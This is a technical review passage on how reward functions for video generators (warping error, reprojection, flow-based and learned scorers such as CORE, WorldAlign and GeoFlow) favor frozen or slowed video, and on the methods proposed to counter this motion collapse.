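*Attacking Optical Flow* (2019) showed that a patch covering less than 1 percent of the image could distort flow networks' estimates well beyond the patch, often erasing the motion of whole objects. Classical methods without neural networks resisted the attack. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* (2021) reports that minor changes to a network's design prevent patch attacks. Perturbations spread over the whole image are harder to stop, although the paper finds that they must exploit the structure of the particular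 frames.

Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn (2022), in *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow*, tested RAFT itself on driving scenes. They altered both frames by an average of 0.5 percent of the color range, or about one brightness step out of 255. RAFT's estimate of the average motion fell from about 32 pixels to 3.5. Of the five networks they tested, RAFT and a closely related one were among the most accurate and among the least robust.

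This would be harder for a generator than for an attacker. Schmalfuss and colleagues computed a new pattern for each pair of frames. When they used one pattern for all frames, RAFT still estimated about 28.5 pixels of motion. So a generator could not rely on a fixed overlay like the noise pattern that lowered FID, and would have to learn to fit the pattern to each scene. Slowing the object down is much simpler, which may be why the known failures are degenerate.

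Hidden motion would also be easy to miss. If the NewtonRewards analysis used RAFT to measure mean speeds, an object with hidden motion would lower them just as a slow object would. The example videos show that some objects really were gone, but they don't rule out that hidden motion also lowered the speeds.

A second flow estimator could help tell the two apart. A general pattern that Schmalfuss and colleagues designed against RAFT changed RAFT's estimates by 3.5 pixels on average, but those of SpyNet, an older and less accurate network, by only 0.5. The second estimator has to be a different type, since the pattern changed the estimates of the network most like RAFT just as much as RAFT's.

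### Motion rewards without a reference video

Several projects in 2026 have tried to reward plausible motion, some without a known answer for every scene. One of them, *PhyMotion* (2026), judges videos of people by averaging scores for body and joint movement, contact with the ground, and the forces the movement would require. A video of someone standing still could presumably score well on all three.

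Using V-JEPA features to protect motion may also be risky. *PAVXploreRL* (2026), which trains a generator to predict what a robot's camera will see, found that rewarding similarity to the real video's V-JEPA features tends to favor static but high-quality predictions. The mass term in NewtonRewards uses the same kind of comparison, so it may contribute to the remaining 30 percent loss of speed. *PAVXploreRL* subtracts a multiple of the similarity score for a sequence in which the robot does nothing. It uses a separate reward for actions with no matching video.

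Another option is to reward the amount of motion directly, as Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) do with RAFT in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*. *EmoReward* (2026), a method for making videos that convey emotion, asks for a particular amount. One part of its motion score penalizes the second difference of the average flow, much like NewtonRewards, and other parts penalize uneven speed, flicker and mismatches between frames. It combines this smoothness score with a measure of activity:

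s = λ r_smooth + (1 − λ)(1 − |E − a|)

Here E rises from 0 toward 1 as average motion increases, a is the target level for the intended emotion, and λ sets the balance between smoothness and closeness to that target. If λ is 0.5 and a is 0.8, a still video with perfect smoothness scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. A video with motion at the target level and a smoothness of 0.9 scores 0.95.

This removes still videos' advantage without needing a simulated reference, but someone has to decide how much motion each video should contain. If no target amount is available, *EmoReward* uses only the smoothness score, and a still video again scores highest.

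## Consistency rewards that favor still video

The motion formula in NewtonRewards gave a motionless video a perfect score. Many measures of smoothness between frames have the same weakness. Generated videos often flicker or change shape from one frame to the next. Developers try to prevent this by rewarding similarity between neighboring frames, but identical frames get the highest reward.

### Warping error

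Warping error tries to allow for movement by using optical flow to line up neighboring frames before comparing their colors. A common form is

E = (1/|Ω|) Σ ‖ I_{t+1}( p + F_t(p) ) − I_t(p) ‖

Here I_t is frame t, F_t(p) is the estimated displacement of pixel p, and the sum runs over Ω, the pixels visible in both frames. If a ball moves five pixels to the right and the flow is correct, the formula compares the ball with itself, so the movement adds nothing to the error.

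Movement almost always leaves some mismatch because shadows shift, fast objects blur and flow estimates are slightly off. A frozen clip has zero flow and identical frames, so its error is zero, which makes it a degenerate solution.

### Repeating frames

Li and colleagues measured how strongly such scores favor still video. They took 120 edited videos from VE-Bench, a collection with human ratings, and made three altered versions of each. The first kept every second frame and showed it twice, the second kept every fourth frame and showed it four times, and the third repeated the opening frame throughout. All versions had the same length. The table also gives the average similarity between the DINO features of neighboring frames, another common measure of consistency.

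| Version | Warping error | DINO similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Original edit | 33.20 | 0.869 |
| Every second frame, shown twice | 23.39 | 0.919 |
| Every fourth frame, shown four times | 16.08 | 0.950 |
| First frame throughout | 0.03 | 1.000 |

A stuttering video has a lower error than a smooth one, even though repeating frames makes the remaining jumps larger. When each frame appears twice, about half of the neighboring pairs are identical, so the other pairs must have an average error of about 47 to give an overall average of 23.39. That is 1.4 times the original error for a jump twice as long, and the same calculation gives 1.9 times for a jump four times as long. Because the error grows more slowly than the jump, each partial loss of motion improves the score, and an optimizer can approach a frozen clip gradually.

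The composite reward in this study combined the two consistency measures with scores for following the instruction and preserving the source video. One of the three altered versions scored highest in 97 percent of cases, compared with the 75 percent expected from choosing at random among the four versions. Without the consistency measures, an altered version scored highest in only 62 percent of cases, so those measures were the main cause of the high scores for altered versions.

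Scorers trained on human judgments did little better. VideoReward, trained on people's choices between videos, ranked an altered version first in 76 percent of cases, about the same as chance. Its separate motion-quality score did so in 98 percent. Claude Opus 4.8, which rated a different set of edits from 1 to 7, gave frozen clips the lowest average (3.71) but rated videos with every second frame repeated slightly above the originals (5.38 against 5.29).

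The human raters, by contrast, preferred the original in 96 percent of votes against the mildest alteration, in 98 percent against the version that kept only every fourth frame, and in every vote against clips that animated the first frame with motion from an unrelated video.

Comparing the composite with human quality ratings of unaltered edits would not have revealed the problem. On the unaltered VE-Bench edits, the rank correlation was 0.55, the second-highest of the scorers tested. Those edits all contained some motion, so the correlation shows little about how the composite scores a video that has lost its motion.

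### Loss of motion during optimization

Li and colleagues call the resulting failure *motion collapse*. Best of N did not cause it in their tests, probably because the generator's ordinary outputs included nothing like the clips with repeated frames.

During latent optimization, the researchers spent the first 40 steps matching the appearance of a reference edit. For the next 80, they optimized the composite reward but capped its appearance scores, so that only the consistency part could improve. Their measure of motion fell from 0.044 to 0.020, while CLIP's score for agreement with the prompt rose from 0.61 to 0.72. A developer who used CLIP as the held-out metric would have concluded that the edit had improved.

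They also fine-tuned two generators, UniVideo and CogVideoX-2b, by backpropagating through the last denoising step. The table shows the average change in motion.

| Reward | UniVideo | CogVideoX-2b |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | −61% | +19% |
| VideoScore (temporal consistency) | −21% | −42% |
| "RAFT flow" | −35% | −88% |
| Motion-aware reward | +1% | +9% |

The UniVideo figures cover only clips that moved noticeably before training. Over all UniVideo clips, the composite reduced motion by 28 percent. The samples are also small. CogVideoX-2b had eight source videos, and the significance level reported for the UniVideo subset (0.016) is what six wins out of six would give.

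Li and colleagues give no formula for the "RAFT flow" reward, but it most likely rewards low warping error, since that is the RAFT-based measure in their composite. Although the name suggests a reward for movement, it would then favor less motion, which would explain the losses of 35 and 88 percent. A different flow reward in the same study, which compared the motion in the edited video with that in the source, increased motion by 12 percent.

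### Training a scorer against faked motion

The motion-aware reward in the table is a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, that Li and colleagues first trained on human ratings of about 7,700 edits. After this training, its internal features contained little usable information about mild losses of motion. A simple classifier using these features told original edits from frozen clips with 96.2 percent accuracy, but told them from clips in which every second frame was a repeat with only 52.9 percent accuracy.

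The researchers therefore gave the model the differences between frames as a second input:

Δ_t = tanh( x_{t+1} − x_t )

Here x_t holds the pixel values of frame t, and tanh limits large differences to the range −1 to 1. Repeated frames produce zeros, which are easy to detect. The model then learned from pairs of videos to score the original above the versions with repeated frames.

With only these pairs, the model could have learned to score any change between frames as good, and a generator could then have earned reward by shaking the picture. The researchers therefore added pairs in which the worse video had faked motion, which they made by randomly shifting each frame of a real edit by up to 6 pixels and rotating it by up to 2 degrees. A third part of the training kept the new scores correlated with those of the earlier version, so that the model would still account for other aspects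 of quality.

| Version of the scorer | Original above repeated frames | Original above shaken frames | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 0.57 |
| Without frame differences | 47% | 67% | 0.56 |
| Without faked motion | 100% | 53% | 0.49 |
| Without the link to earlier scores | 87% | 100% | 0.40 |

The complete scorer also handled alterations that were not in its training data. It ranked the original higher 91 percent of the time when the middle of the clip was frozen and 95 percent of the time when the clip ran at a fifth of its speed. It was less reliable when the clip had motion from an unrelated video, agreeing with the human majority 77 percent of the time. A generator might therefore exploit kinds of false motion that random shaking did not cover. No exploit that reduced motion appeared in the fine-tuning runs, but nobody rated the resulting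 videos.

### CORE: updating the scorer alongside the generator

Converting a video latent into pixels at every training step is slow, so some developers train a scorer to work directly on the noisy latent. In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) built such a scorer from the internal features of the generator itself, Wan2.1, an open text-to-video model with 1.3 billion weights. They trained the scorer on pairs of better and worse videos, then froze it and trained the generator to raise its score.

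Without any restraint, the videos blurred by step 15, showed grid patterns by step 24 and collapsed by step 100. When the researchers also kept training the generator on real videos with its original objective, the videos degraded more slowly and in a different way. In the table, the share of moving videos is VBench's dynamic degree, which depends on the size of the RAFT flow.

| Step | Frozen scorer's output | Moving videos | Image quality | Subject consistency |
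|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68% | 67.9 | 96.4 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54% | 67.1 | 97.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 28% | 64.2 | 97.6 |

It is unclear how fast the decline was, because another table in *CORE* lists 67 percent moving videos and an image quality of only 60.0 at step 500. Unlike the formula for warping error, nothing in this scorer's design favors stillness, so a better scorer might have penalized the still videos. By step 1,000, the scorer gave generated latents an average of 0.78 and real ones 0.54. Su and colleagues attribute this to the generator's output moving outside the range of the scorer's training data.

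Their method, also called CORE, updates the scorer's final layers ten times for every update of the generator. The scorer's loss is

L = E[ log( 1 + exp( s_gen − s_good ) ) ] + 0.5 E[ log( 1 + exp( s_bad − s_good ) ) ]

Here s_gen is the score of a generated video, and s_good and s_bad are the scores of a better and a worse real video for the same prompt. The first term lowers the score of current outputs relative to good real videos. On its own, this term could train the scorer only to detect generated video, as happened with LipGAN's discriminator. The second term also trains the scorer to rank real videos by quality.

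The reward term in the generator's loss, max(0, s_good − s_gen), also has a limited target. Like the lip-sync loss, it aims for the real video's score, and it becomes zero once the generated video reaches that score. A second term pulls the generated video's features toward the real video's, and a third continues the original training.

Updating the scorer was not enough without these changes. In two runs, Su and colleagues updated it but gave the generator a fixed target score of 0.9. The share of moving videos rose to 84–90 percent, then fell to 17–19 percent. The updated scorer's output stayed near 0.55 for both real and generated videos, so the generator could never reach 0.9, and the loss kept pushing it toward a higher score. The next table compares the generator losses from a common starting point, all with an updated scorer.

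| Generator's loss | Moving videos | Image quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed target of 0.9 | 57% | 64.1 | 96.7 |
| Score of the real video as target | 69% | 65.9 | 95.9 |
| Real video's score and features | 82–85% | 61.2–61.5 | 91.2–91.4 |

Using the real video's score as the target kept motion at about its original level. Matching the real video's features increased motion, because the generator began to copy its camera and object movement for each prompt. Both methods therefore relied heavily on a reference video, as NewtonRewards did on simulated videos.

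The extra motion came with lower image quality. The main results in *CORE* are somewhat better than those in the table, with 87 percent moving videos and an image quality of 64.4, still below the original 67.9. VBench's total score rose from 83.96 to 84.92. The study has no human ratings and used the final loss for only about 100 generator updates. One of the runs that later collapsed had 90 percent moving videos after its first 100 updates, so CORE's stability over longer training is unproven.

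### Three-dimensional consistency and the camera

When a camera moves through a room, the walls and furniture should look like one solid scene from every position. In generated videos, cupboards may bend or vanish as the view changes. Developers can penalize this with *reprojection error*. A frozen geometry network estimates a 3D position for every pixel and a camera position for every frame. A program combines the points into one scene, projects them back into each frame and compares the colors:

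E = (1/|Ω|) Σ ‖ I_n(x) − Î_n(x) ‖²

I_n is the generated frame, Î_n is the projection, and Ω is the set of pixels with a valid projection. If the camera barely moves, every frame shows nearly the same view, and the projections match well even if the estimated 3D shape is wrong. A still view is therefore again a degenerate solution.

He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *WorldAlign*, dealt with this in two ways. They first used a segmentation network to outline the moving subject, such as a dog or a train, and left it out of the comparison. Otherwise, a walking dog would leave a trail of 3D points across the scene and raise the error. They then added a penalty for too little camera movement:

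R_cam = −max( 0, τ − m )

Here m is the average camera shift between neighboring frames plus the average rotation, and the threshold τ is 0.01. If m is 0.004, the penalty is 0.006. The penalty is zero once m reaches 0.01, so the generator gains nothing from moving the camera any faster. But the formula does not distinguish a smooth pan from a shaky camera, since both add to m.

A third reward covers the subject's motion. A vision-language model answers yes-or-no questions written for each scene, such as whether a bear visibly moves its limbs, and the reward is the share of "yes" answers. The table shows what each part contributed for Wan2.2, a generator with 5 billion weights. The last column is the share of videos in which the vision-language model judged that the subject moved as intended.

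| Rewards | Reprojection error | Moving videos | Moving subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.0396 | 63% | 63% |
| Whole-frame reprojection | 0.0223 | 24% | 18% |
| Whole-frame reprojection and camera | 0.0272 | 64% | 22% |
| Reprojection without the subject | 0.0215 | 42% | 55% |
| Reprojection without the subject, and camera | 0.0262 | 70% | 64% |
| All three, without the subject in reprojection | 0.0260 | 72% | 85% |

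In the third row, the camera penalty restored the share of moving videos to its original level, but most subjects stayed frozen. Rewarding movement in general therefore does not ensure that subjects move. VBench's motion measure cannot detect this problem, because a camera pan across a motionless dog also produces optical flow.

The generators with the lowest reprojection errors produced videos with less motion than before. Adding the camera penalty raised the error from 0.0215 to 0.0262, so part of the earlier improvement had come from holding the camera still. He and colleagues found the same pattern in a rival method, Epipolar-DPO. It had the lowest geometric errors in their comparison but cut the share of moving videos from 63 to 31 percent.

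The subject reward and the last column use the same questions, so the rise to 85 percent is not independent evidence. Human ratings of a larger generator are more convincing. Raters compared videos for 20 prompts. In 80 percent of judgments they found the subjects more consistent in the WorldAlign video, and in 10 percent they preferred the original generator's video.

### GeoFlow

Ackermann, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GeoFlow*, compared two flow fields. One is the flow that a network estimates from the frames. The other is the flow that the camera's movement would cause if everything in the scene were rigid. The error at each pixel is

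e = ‖F_est − F_rigid‖ / ( ‖F_est‖ + ‖F_rigid‖ + ε )

This error lies between 0 and 1, and dividing by the size of the flows makes it harder to lower by slowing everything down. If the estimated flow is 10 pixels and the rigid flow is 5 in the same direction, with ε = 1.5, the error is 5/16.5, or 0.30. If all motion slows to a tenth of the speed, the error is 0.5/3, or 0.17. Slowing down still lowers the error, but much less than in NewtonRewards, where the penalty would fall to a hundredth of its original value.

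The reward multiplies this flow score by a score for consistent depth. A second part uses the estimated flow to warp each frame onto the next, then compares the DINO features of the two. This closely resembles warping error, but it compares features instead of colors, and it had a similar effect.

| Reward | Average flow (pixels) |
|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 6.9 |
| Geometry part only | 5.8 |
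| DINO part only | 1.9 |
| Both | 2.6 |

Ackermann and colleagues argue that much of the lost flow came from wobbling backgrounds and drifting textures rather than real motion. To check, they asked Gemini 3.0 Flash to rate the motion. For scenes with moving objects and short prompts, its average rating rose from 6.0 to 6.5 out of 10. But they instructed it to give a clean static video about 5 and any moving video with artifacts less than 5. A video could therefore gain points by losing both its artifacts and most of its motion, so the ratings don't measure how much intended movement survived.

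In a separate test with more favorable results, He and colleagues trained Wan2.2 with GeoFlow on their own prompts, and the share of moving videos rose from 63 to 67 percent. That measure counts moving videos instead of averaging the size of the flow, so many videos could slow down and still count as moving.

*GeoFlow* also lists scenes its reward handles badly. When someone opens a drawer, the contents have no matching pixels in the earlier frame, so the flow estimate and the reward become unreliable. The reward does not penalize some sudden changes because they happen between the sampled frames. It may also remove acceptable movement from things that are neither rigid nor clearly separate objects, such as a waving tent, and may penalize turbulent water and fire.

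#### Smooth camera movement

An, Kupyn and colleagues (2026), in *VGGRPO*, combined a depth-based reprojection reward with one for smooth camera movement. Its penalty divides each change in the camera's velocity by the speeds before and after it:

e = ‖v_i − v_{i−1}‖ / ( ‖v_i‖ + ‖v_{i−1}‖ )

Speeds of 1 and 3 in the same direction give 2/4, or 0.5. Dividing both speeds by three still gives 0.5, so this part does not reward the generator for slowing the camera by the same factor throughout. If the camera does not move, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and the result depends on how the program handles that case.

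On VBench's standard prompts, the share of moving videos fell from 42 to 40 percent. An and colleagues attribute this to less camera shake, which lowers the flow even if the intended motion stays the same. That is plausible, but they did not measure camera shake and intended motion separately. On their own prompts, dynamic degree fell from 87 to 84 percent, while two earlier geometry methods scored 76 percent.

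### Paying for movement

Choi and colleagues added their movement reward after fine-tuning Wan2.1 with VideoReward, which they call VideoAlign. This fine-tuning changed the generator drastically. VideoReward includes the motion-quality score that ranked altered clips first in 98 percent of Li and colleagues' cases.

| Training reward | Moving videos | VBench overall |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 54% | 76.0 |
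| VideoAlign | 3% | 71.0 |
| VideoAlign and HPSv3 | 6% | 80.4 |
| VideoAlign, HPSv3 and movement | 75% | 84.1 |

The last two rows use the image-preference scorer HPSv3 in place of VideoAlign's visual-quality score. Overall benchmark scores can mislead, as in the third row, where the total rose by more than four points while almost all the videos stopped moving. VBench includes dynamic degree in its total, but gains on other measures can outweigh a drop in it.

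The movement reward uses RAFT, as does VBench's count of moving videos, so the 75 percent is not a held-out result. The reward's effect also depended on the training method. Choi and colleagues trained a second generator, SkyReels, with the same mixture of rewards, using their own method and two others. The share of moving videos rose from 65 to 72 percent with their method but fell to 48 and 51 percent with the other two.

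Across the VE-Bench edits, the amount of motion was almost unrelated to human quality ratings (rank correlation −0.09). A reward that keeps rising with optical flow could also encourage shaking or needless camera movement, which is why WorldAlign's penalty stops at a threshold.

The static baseline that *PAVXploreRL* subtracts for its robot videos works differently. In simplified form, the reward is

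r = −‖z − P(a)‖ + λ ‖z − P(0)‖

Here z denotes the V-JEPA features of the generated video, P(a) the features predicted for the robot's actions, and P(0) those predicted for no action. Suppose a frozen video is at distance 5 from P(a) and 1 from P(0), while a moving but imperfect one is at distances 6 and 5. Without the second term, the frozen video scores higher, at −5 compared with −6. With λ = 0.5, the moving video scores higher, at −3.5 compared with −4.5.

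The subtraction does not encourage exaggerated motion as long as λ is below 1. Moving away from P(a) can increase the distance from P(0) by at most the same amount, and λ shrinks that gain, so an exact match with P(a) still scores highest. The method depends on an accurate prediction for the requested actions and on a clear meaning for "no action". A robot's controls provide that meaning, but a text prompt such as "a busy street at night" does not.
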